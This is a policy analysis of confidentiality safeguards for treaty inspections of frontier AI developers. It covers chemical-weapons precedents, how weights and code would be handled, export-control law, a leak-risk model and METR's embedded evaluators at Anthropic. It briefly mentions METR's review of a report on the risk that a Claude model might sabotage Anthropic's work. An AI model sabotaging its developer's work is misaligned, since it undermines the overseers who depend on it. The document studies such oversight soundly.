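Governments also negotiated a confidentiality text for a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to War on the Rocks, the protocol failed partly because of disputes over commercial secrets. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces the text as it stood early that year. The text improved on the chemical annex in several ways. Staff would have promised secrecy indefinitely, and a state could have refused office staff as well as inspectors. The organisation's log of who opened confidential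 files would have been kept for ten years. A state could also have started a dispute over damage to one of its companies. But the text had no formula for compensation, and negotiators had not agreed whether anyone could waive the organisation's own immunity.

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the officials who enforce the Act to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code, and to request only data that are strictly necessary. They must also delete the data once they no longer need them, which limits what can later be stolen. But Article 78 doesn't mention model weights, review rooms or officials' later jobs. It was written for regulators who answer to European courts, so it offers little guidance on handling an inspector from a rival state.

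Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, an article for the legal website Just Security, that states can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify, report and audit. The auditors would also need secrecy terms, since a carelessly written audit report could reveal a training method.

### Which chemical rules would still work

| Rule in the chemical annex | Suitable for AI? | Suggested change |
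|---|---|---|
| Request only the minimum information | Needs rewriting | List the permitted requests for each AI rule |
| Classify secrets at three levels | Needs rewriting | Add a category that never leaves the site |
| Record nothing irrelevant | Needs rewriting | Keep notes and devices at the site |
| Lock sensitive papers up at the site | Carries over | Give inspectors fingerprints of the stored files |
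| Stay silent after leaving the job | Carries over | Drop the five-year limit on personal agreements |
| Let states refuse named inspectors | Carries over | Include office staff and disclose work histories |
| Report only relevant facts | Needs rewriting | Use fixed wording and compare earlier reports |
| Investigate leaks | Needs rewriting | Start the same day and treat copying as a breach |
| Exempt the organisation from liability | Fails | Create a compensation fund in advance |

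The duty to request only the minimum is a weak limit in AI, because almost any file could be relevant. MIRI's draft calls for all the code and data. A closed list of what inspectors may request would protect companies better. To check a cap on chips, for example, inspectors could ask for chip counts, serial numbers and supply records, but nothing about software. For anything not on the list, they would have to give a written reason and let the company offer other evidence first.

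The list would be of little use if inspectors could punish a company for relying on it. Under MIRI's draft, an American and a Chinese inspector must each approve a supervised run in writing, and the technical body can refuse the run if it thinks it has seen too little. A Chinese inspector could delay an American company's run until the company disclosed more. To prevent this, the annex could send disputed requests to a small panel with two days to decide, and bar inspectors from withholding approval over a request the panel had rejected.

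The three chemical levels could cover most of the rest of what inspectors learn, but weights need a separate category because even the most careful archive should not hold them. The following allocation is a suggestion:

| Level | What would belong there | Who could have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Inspection dates, general findings | Member governments |
| Protected | Chip inventories, wiring plans, power records | The inspectorate and named officials |
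| Highly protected | Training code, settings, interview notes, secret test questions | Nobody outside the site, except that the side that wrote the questions keeps them |
| Sealed | Weights, snapshots, customers' prompts, raw readings of a model's internal activity | Nobody except the owner; only a jointly checked machine may process them |

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, likewise proposes that companies confidentially submit hardware inventories to a verification body, covering chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling. Krawec rates this as hard to do at present because no such body exists. Some of this information may be less secret than it seems, since MIRI's draft estimates that intelligence services can probably already locate data centres with around 10,000 advanced chips. The wiring and security arrangements would be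 harder to learn from a satellite.

Under the chemical rules, the level depends mainly on the harm a leak would do. Under the biological text, it also depended on how much a leak would help someone else. An AI annex needs this second test because an old model may be worth little to its owner but a great deal to a group that wants to make a weapon.

Limiting the length of inspectors' notes is a difficult way to control what they contain. Ten handwritten pages hold about 18,000 characters, enough for 180 sentences the length of the earlier example about the order of mathematics problems. If the company read the notes to check them, it would learn what the inspectors suspected. The notebooks could instead stay at the site in a safe with two locks, so that neither side could open it alone. Inspectors would write their report there and take only the report away.

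The same safe could hold the drives with the training records. A locked cabinet is usually enough in a chemical plant, but a company could replace a digital file without leaving a trace. Inspectors should therefore take home the file's fingerprint, made with the secret random number described earlier.

An unlimited duty of secrecy has precedent beyond the biological text. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that Japan pressed for especially strict non-disclosure rules for IAEA inspectors. Most algorithmic secrets will be out of date within five years, but details of a site's security may not be. The biological text released staff from this duty only if the organisation had declassified or published the information. Under that wording, a former inspector could not discuss a training method that a university had independently discovered and taught to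 its students, so the duty needs an exception for facts that become public in other ways.

Governments could keep the right to refuse inspectors, but they should give the company each candidate's work history and 14 days to comment, as in American lawsuits. For challenge inspections, MIRI's draft requires both the accusing and the inspected state to approve the team. The two states would have to agree on the names in advance, or the inspected state could delay the visit by rejecting everyone.

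Wherever possible, reports should state a conclusion without the figures behind it. For example, a government needs to know whether the declared work leaves enough chip time for a forbidden run, but the exact percentage used for training might let a rival predict when the next model is due. Someone also has to compare each report with earlier ones, as with clean-team summaries. A government that doubts the conclusion could send an analyst to examine the evidence at the site, which would meet some of the demand for independent analysis without sending the raw records to both capitals.

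### New clauses for weights and code

The first new clause would forbid inspectors from copying, displaying or receiving any part of the weights. A guarded cluster could load them for an agreed check if both sides erased its memory afterwards. The clause would therefore replace the duty in MIRI's draft to hand over snapshots. It would also have to cover data that could be used to reconstruct the weights, such as readings of a model's internal activity. A limit of ten megabytes of data leaving the site per visit would allow a long report with charts, but removing the 500-gigabyte compressed copy described earlier would take 50,000 visits.

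Inspectors could use only machines that both sides had checked. Their phones, laptops and watches would stay outside the building, and they would agree in advance to be searched for storage devices on the way out. Diplomatic immunity normally rules out such a search, so the organisation would have to waive it for this purpose. Inspectors could still send coded messages to headquarters from their hotel, as chemical inspectors may. Those messages could include an algorithmic secret that an inspector had remembered, but not the weights.

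A cap on test queries should count the answers that leave the site, because answers that stay inside can't train a rival's model. A lifetime cap of 3,000 full answers per model might be a reasonable start. If none of the 3,000 was dangerous, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than about 0.1 per cent of the model's answers to similar questions would be dangerous. The cap would also be well under the roughly 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a distillation attack. It would have to apply to all inspectors together, because otherwise four governments could each take 3,000 answers and pool all 12,000.

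A person would still have to read training code to check compliance with some rules. The annex could require a review room with an offline computer and no printouts, and limit the readers to two or three people whom both governments had accepted. They would see only the parts of the code relevant to the rule being checked. The company could watch for copying but could not record what the readers searched for.

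Limits on later employment are harder to write. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at $80,000–130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000–3 million. A two-year ban on working for AI developers would therefore deter good applicants unless the inspectorate paid them while it lasted. If 14 inspectors left each year, 28 would be under the ban at any time, and paying them $500,000 each would cost $14 million a year, which governments trying to protect models worth billions can afford.

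Enforcing the ban would be harder than paying for it. California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a job, so the United States would probably need a federal law. China would have to keep its own former inspectors out of Chinese laboratories. MIRI's draft provides for monitoring the jobs of people who used to do restricted research, and a register could do the same for former inspectors. It would catch those who openly joined a developer but miss any who advised one in private.

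An inspector who notices an obvious security flaw in the server holding the weights should tell the company immediately, in person, and leave the only written note in the safe. Inspectors might take the chemical annex's rule against recording irrelevant information as a reason to say nothing, but a thief could then use the flaw to take the model. If the inspector reported it to headquarters, several governments might learn how to break in before the company had fixed it. The other government would need to know only if the flaw affected the equipment used for the inspection.

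Dangerous discoveries may need a different exception. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body may share detailed information with governments or the public if this could be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. The draft also protects people who report violations in good faith, and cancels any secrecy contract that would stop them. But an inspector could use that protection to give a company's code to a foreign government as supposed evidence. A safer rule would protect inspectors who report a violation to the inspectorate and tell it which locked file to examine, but not those who take the file.

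The annex would have to protect user data both from inspectors and from companies that might share too much in trying to be helpful. MIRI's commentary mentions that training data might include health records, banking data and classified material, and customers' prompts can contain all of these too. The annex could allow a sealed machine to process a random sample of user data and require it to delete the sample after the check. No inspector would read a prompt unless a court or another independent authority in the host country approved it. Getting approval would be slow, but checks on chip use rarely depend on what a customer wrote.

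### When showing something counts as exporting it

A company that followed the annex could still break the law at home. The commentary on MIRI's draft describes the American "deemed export" rule, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the United States. The company must first get a licence from BIS. MIRI mentions the rule as a tool for restricting research, but it would also affect inspections, because letting a foreign inspector read controlled source code, or explaining it aloud, can count as an export.

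Whether a licence is needed depends partly on the inspector's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a Chinese inspector in a Californian review room might need one when a British colleague did not. Much training code may not be controlled, but the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows that the government can require licences for particular models. Under a similar order, even asking a model test questions could require permission.

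License Exception GOV in the American export regulations already covers certain exports for IAEA safeguards and OPCW inspections. An AI agreement could have a similar exception, limited to named inspectors, listed information and the purpose of the visit. The exception would not cover an inspector later giving the code to a laboratory. Military technology would need separate treatment because the State Department controls it under other rules.

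China has comparable restrictions. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data as well as goods, and applies when a Chinese person or company provides a controlled item to a foreign person, even if the item stays in China. A separate catalogue of restricted technologies includes some kinds of AI. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. It is unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as such an agency, so a Chinese company would want its government to settle the question before the first visit.

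The same laws could also restrict equipment. If American inspectors supplied the chips for a guarded cluster in China, they might need a licence to bring them. Neither government should have to approve each visit, because an official could then block an inspection by leaving an application unanswered. The exceptions to these laws would have to be in force before the agreement allowed inspections.

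### Paying for a loss that cannot be reversed

The chemical weapons procedure for leaks, which allows three months for a progress report, would be too slow for model weights. The AI annex should count unauthorised copying as a breach even if nobody has seen the copy used. If a drive went missing, the company could stop equipment from leaving the site, and the inquiry would start that day. Another team would continue the inspection, because otherwise a dishonest company could invent a leak to stop it.

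The OPCW's confidentiality annex requires the organization to report to its members each year on how it handles confidential information. An AI inspectorate's report should also separate mistakes in handling documents from suspected thefts, so that companies can judge the risk better than they can from the OPCW's published totals.

The organisation's exemption from liability is the rule that most clearly fails, because no court can recover every copy of a stolen model. Governments could pay into a fund to compensate companies for leaks before inspections begin. Suppose a leak costs a company $4 billion in lost sales and each inspection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. The expected cost is then $4 million per inspection. At 20 challenge inspections a year, the most MIRI's draft allows in one country, the fund would need an average of $80 million a year. It would also need a large reserve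 or insurance, since a leak could happen in the first month.

The company would still have to show that the inspection probably caused the loss, because hackers might have stolen the same file earlier, and a company with poor security would be tempted to blame the inspectors. Records of what entered and left the site should settle many claims about weights. Claims about algorithmic secrets would be harder, so the annex could borrow the American rule that shifts the burden of proof to the government once the company has presented enough evidence.

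Money would not repair the damage to national security, so the annex should also discourage governments from using what their inspectors learn. The biological text would have made a state responsible for any secrets its observer acquired, although negotiators had not yet agreed on the wording. An AI agreement could apply this rule to every inspector a government nominates, and make it a violation to use a model obtained through an inspection. A sealed machine could compare a suspected copy with the original without revealing either, but only if the accused government admitted to having the file.

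## Could firms trust foreign inspectors with their secrets?

A compensation fund would reduce companies' losses from a leak, but they would still have to decide whether to support inspections or lobby against them. The American chemical and drug industries faced that decision in the 1990s and made opposite choices.

### Why chemical companies said yes and drug companies said no

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented most of the American industry, advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade. Its members let officials practise inspections at their plants and helped shape the rules on confidentiality. In 1997 the association lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty.

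The association's members would have lost business if the United States had stayed out of the Convention. From 2000, the Convention barred member countries from trading Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, with countries outside it. The association estimated that staying out would put about $600 million of American exports at risk each year. That was only about 1 per cent of the industry's exports, but inspections also looked like a small burden, because most companies covered by the treaty expected only to fill in a form. The companies also wanted the public to stop associating them with poison gas.

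PhRMA, the drug companies' association, opposed routine inspections under a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that governments negotiated from 1995 to 2001. It would accept visits only in response to a specific, well-supported accusation. A 2001 American estimate put the average cost of developing a new drug at about $800 million. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a microbe it has bred for years to produce more of an antibiotic. A few cells on a swab could be enough to grow the strain, much as one copy of a weights file is enough to run the model. Companies also feared that a visit would link their names to germ warfare, even if the inspectors found nothing.

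Drug companies already admitted government inspectors to check the quality of their medicines, because they could not sell them otherwise. They had no such commercial incentive to accept inspections under the protocol. The United States had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, and American companies would lose no markets if the country stayed out of the protocol.

The Bush administration rejected the protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told other governments that the draft would endanger national security and confidential business information without doing much to catch cheats. Trade secrets were probably not the deciding reason. The draft already let the host decide how much to show on routine visits, and Britain and Germany, which also had large drug companies, were willing to finish the negotiations. In September 2001, the New York Times revealed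 secret American research on defences against germ weapons, which inspections might have exposed. Industry opposition still mattered, because no large American industry was urging the government to sign, the way chemical companies had in 1997.

Like the drug companies, AI developers could lose valuable secrets through inspections, and what they could gain depends on the agreement. Governments could copy the trade rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance by allowing sales of advanced chips only to companies that accept inspections. Without a rule like that, a developer that refused inspections to protect its secrets might lose nothing, while competitors that accepted them risked theirs.

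### A simple test of whether to accept

A company that cared only about money would accept inspections if the expected loss from leaks was smaller than the agreement's value to it:

[1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>] × *L* < *V*

Here *p* is the chance that one visit leaks a valuable secret, *n* is the number of visits, *L* is the loss that compensation would not cover, and *V* is what the company gains from the agreement. The bracketed term is the chance of at least one leak.

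Even if each visit has only a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a leak, 100 visits have a 9.5 per cent chance of causing at least one. Inspectors who visited a site 20 times a year would make 100 visits in five years. If a leak would cost the company $4 billion, as the previous section assumed, and it received no compensation, its expected loss over those five years would be about $380 million. A company that valued the agreement at $200 million should therefore refuse it.

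The company should accept inspections only if the risk of a leak per visit is below about 0.05 per cent. The OPCW's clean record would be too short to show that the risk is this low, even if every leak had come to light. The company would have to base its estimate on the safeguards at its own site. The calculation also assumes that visits are independent, but one dishonest inspector or faulty device could compromise many of them.

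The formula also ignores the chance that hackers would have stolen the same secrets anyway. Suppose hackers have a 5 per cent chance of stealing a firm's secrets each year, which gives them a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten years. Adding 100 inspections raises the total chance of a loss to 46 per cent, so the inspectors add about 6 percentage points, rather than the 9.5 that the formula gives.

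A government would calculate differently, because it counts national security and the safety of people with no stake in the company. The table uses invented figures and the 9.5 per cent chance of a leak, and the government's loss in it includes the company's.

| | New commercial model: company | New commercial model: government | Older model with military uses: company | Older model with military uses: government |
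|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a leak | $4 billion | $14 billion | $0.5 billion | $30 billion |
| Expected loss | $0.38 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.05 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Value of the agreement | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | $0.2 billion | $2 billion |
| Decision | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

The government could pay the company about $180 million to make up the difference for the new model, or order it to comply. It would keep inspectors away from the older model even though the company was willing to admit them.

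Much of the political disagreement is about *V*, the value of an agreement. A government that thinks uncontrolled AI could kill many of its citizens may value an agreement so highly that losing some secrets hardly matters, while one that doubts this will mostly notice the leaks. Neither can estimate *V* with nearly the precision of the chemical industry's export figures.

### Six outsiders at Anthropic

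Anthropic provides the closest current test of a developer's willingness to show its secrets. In September, its chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for other companies.

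Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving this access to a team from METR, an American non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. The evaluators can instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

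EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. Keeping the work on its own equipment gives Anthropic some of the protection of a review room. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

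Terms have varied a good deal over the past year, as the table shows.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Could a company block publication? | What a company could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning, and private information about their use of AI | No, but it could leave the pilot silently | Any non-public information about itself |
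| Review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | Yes | Any part |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews | METR controlled its conclusions | Any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | No | Material in the agreed categories |

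The power to veto a report matters even if the company never uses it, because evaluators may soften their conclusions in advance. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have stopped their review. They said that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

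METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published on 5 November, came closer to an inspection. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR examined test scores, headcount, training compute and the company's internal use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

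*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the METR staff worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models. The assessment is therefore evidence about how a company shares data and methods, but not about letting outsiders near the weights. Other checks might need access to the weights. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI model host Hugging Face, as saying that someone who wants to reproduce a test may need them.

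### What the public could not see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted from the public version a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. The redacted material included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them.

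Anthropic had redacted far less in the spring, when METR reviewed its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. There were five redactions, and in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that disclosing the redacted material would have significant drawbacks and little value to the public. The difference is probably due to the subject matter. An outsider can often judge whether a monitoring system works without learning how to train a better model, but evidence about why research is speeding up may consist of algorithmic secrets.

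Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. His argument seems plausible for much of the material. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether Anthropic also removed material that was merely embarrassing.

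This would be a serious problem for an agreement to limit the speed of AI research. Suppose the limit were twice the old rate. METR's estimate ranges from well below that limit to well above it, and most of the evidence that might show whether the limit had been exceeded is secret. An American who trusts METR might accept its verdict, but a Chinese official would have little reason to. Publishing the evidence would give Chinese developers the methods that Anthropic wanted to protect.

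The access still let an outsider correct a misleading public impression without revealing the data behind it. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

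Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can. Developers could then learn from each other's safety work, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions. Being able to judge the evaluators probably matters most for a treaty, because a government cannot rely on inspectors whose work it cannot check.

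### Doubts about independence

A company can also limit an investigation by refusing to supply information. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on this. A treaty would need to give inspectors the right to finish such a check, or at least to report that the company had stopped it.

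Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no money from those companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers a valuable payment in kind.

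METR says it relies mainly on donations, refuses those from employees of leading AI companies, and discloses conflicts of interest it cannot remove. One member of the team assessing Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Job offers would be a problem for treaty inspectors too, because a developer could hire those who had been helpful, or hint that it might.

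Gyges' point about Anthropic's power to end METR's access is the most convincing, because METR concedes part of it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes the pilot with four companies, METR says that its need for good working relationships made it slower to challenge redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But the November assessment did criticise the effect of Anthropic's redactions, which is a modest sign of independence because it put METR's future access at some risk.

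Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed making embedded evaluators part of American legislation. If a law required companies to admit them, evaluators could criticise a company without fear of losing access.

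### Why METR is an easier guest than a rival's official

A company would let METR's staff in partly because of the same ties that worry METR's critics. Anthropic had worked with METR for a year before offering it a desk. METR doesn't sell a competing model, so it would have little use for a stolen training method, and a leak would probably end its work with every developer. Its staff can also be sued in American courts.

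Companies can also examine METR's precautions. METR (2026) said in February that it sorts information into six levels of secrecy and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model writes. New employees practise answering awkward questions without revealing confidential information, and METR records slips and near-misses. These precautions would also suit an international inspectorate.

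METR is not immune to attack. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. It believes the attackers got no sensitive information. An evaluator that works for several developers would be an attractive target for a state, which could try to steal all their secrets from one small organisation. Anthropic avoids some of this risk by keeping METR's work on its own equipment.

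An official from a rival state would have few of METR's reasons to be discreet. Anthropic can let METR read a secret and then keep it out of the published report, because it is mainly worried about the report's readers. An American laboratory hosting a Chinese inspector, or a Chinese laboratory hosting an American one, would be worried about the inspector. Redaction would come too late, because the person most likely to misuse the secret would already have read it.

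Anthropic's experience is therefore encouraging for domestic oversight but offers little evidence about foreign inspectors. No leak from METR's work at Anthropic is publicly known, but the assessment of research speed amounted to only about 27 weeks of one person's work, and a leak of methods could go unnoticed for years.

### Who should read the code?

States have usually inspected each other directly under bilateral agreements. *Who Watches?*, a study by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues published by Uppsala University, counted 99 verification arrangements in 31 agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 arrangements. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other under 53 per cent of arrangements, a body created by the treaty inspected under 26 per cent, and an existing outside body inspected under 21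 per cent.

International bodies had a larger role when relations were bad. They accounted for 21 per cent of the arrangements but carried out nine of the 13 kinds of challenge inspection in the data. They also tended to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other examined particular objects in more depth. The figures show which inspectors governments chose, not how well those inspectors kept secrets. Most of the older agreements dealt with armies and weapons, so companies had little say in them.

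Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with government oversight of laboratories under bilateral arrangements and building an international inspectorate later. That order is sensible, although their data mostly concern states inspecting each other, which is much harder for a company to accept than inspection by its own government.

| Who inspects | What protects the company | What could go wrong | Would the other government believe the result? |
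|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state's officials | Each side can retaliate for a leak | They tell developers at home what they learned | Yes, since its own people saw the evidence |
| International body | Inspectors owe a duty to the organisation | A member of staff secretly works for a government | Probably, if it has a say in who is hired |
| Nationals of neutral countries | Their governments have less to gain | A developer or a larger state recruits them later | Perhaps, if both sides chose them |
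| Host's officials, with foreign observers | Foreigners watch the procedure without reading the code | The officials hide a violation | Only if the observers can check what the officials examined |

Officials from a rival state would be the most convincing inspectors but also the most dangerous. Mutual inspection works best when both sides have similar secrets to lose. Leading American developers would lose more from a leak of training methods, because they are still ahead. Chinese companies that publish their weights have less to lose from a copied model, but they may fear that an American counting their chips would discover how they got round export controls. Each side might then accept inspections only of what it minds least about showing.

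An international body would make spying harder, but UNSCOM's history in Iraq shows that spying would still be possible. If inspectors come from many countries, more governments might also receive a stolen secret.

Neutral inspectors are a possible compromise if both sides can agree on who is neutral. After the Korean War, a commission from Sweden, Switzerland, Czechoslovakia and Poland supervised the armistice. South Korea accused the Czechoslovak and Polish members of spying, and in 1956 the American-led command ended the commission's inspections in the South. Finding neutral AI experts might be even harder. Few people outside the United States and China have trained the largest models, and jobs with American or Chinese developers would tempt many of those who have.

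If the host's own officials read the code, the company would run the least risk of losing it abroad, but the foreign government would have to trust its rival's officials. Observers could reduce the need for that trust without seeing the code. They could check that the officials were reading the files whose fingerprints the company had registered, choose at random which files the officials read, and watch them record an answer to an agreed question. But the observers could not tell whether the officials had missed a hidden purpose in the code or had recognized it and lied.

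The four kinds of inspector could share the work. Foreign officials could count chips, and equipment that both sides trust could check training records. Domestic officials could read code under foreign observation, and a small neutral team could read it only when the observers and the hosts disagreed. A developer would then rarely have to expose its methods to foreigners, although a hostile government could force more frequent exposure by disputing every result.

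### What companies and governments say they want

In September, Amodei proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then coordinating among companies and governments in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". The steps need not happen strictly in that order. Karpf reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favourably. But support for a slower pace does not imply consent to a Chinese inspector, and Amodei proposed placing evaluators from METR, not foreign officials, inside the company.

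In his November essay, Amodei supports American coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. These views are consistent, but they limit which inspections Anthropic could accept. An inspection that revealed a valuable training method would help China catch up, even if it confirmed that Anthropic was obeying the agreement.

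The US government has made more progress on domestic evaluators than on foreign ones. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. These institutes might be good hosts for foreign observers because they already employ people who test advanced models.

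Chinese scholars have noticed the conditions attached to American offers. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai examines Anthropic's suggestion that leading laboratories in several countries pause at the same time, with effective verification. It concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part, and discusses the proposal as part of Anthropic's longer effort to position itself on safety. China would have reason to be suspicious of an agreement that opened its laboratories to Americans but left American chip controls in place.

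The Toda Peace Institute, which studies conflict and disarmament, argues that a coalition of democracies would lack the authority to certify the most dangerous systems. The institute proposes giving that power to a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, regional organisations and independent assessors. This might make inspections easier for China to accept, but it would not reassure an American company about who was reading its code.

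The joint US-China study that Shih and colleagues published in November allows for several kinds of inspection, describing oversight, technical proofs and checks built into infrastructure as complementary. The joint research it recommends would be an inexpensive way to find out how much the two sides can show each other, because engineers could begin with an openly available model and old chips, without exposing any company's secrets.
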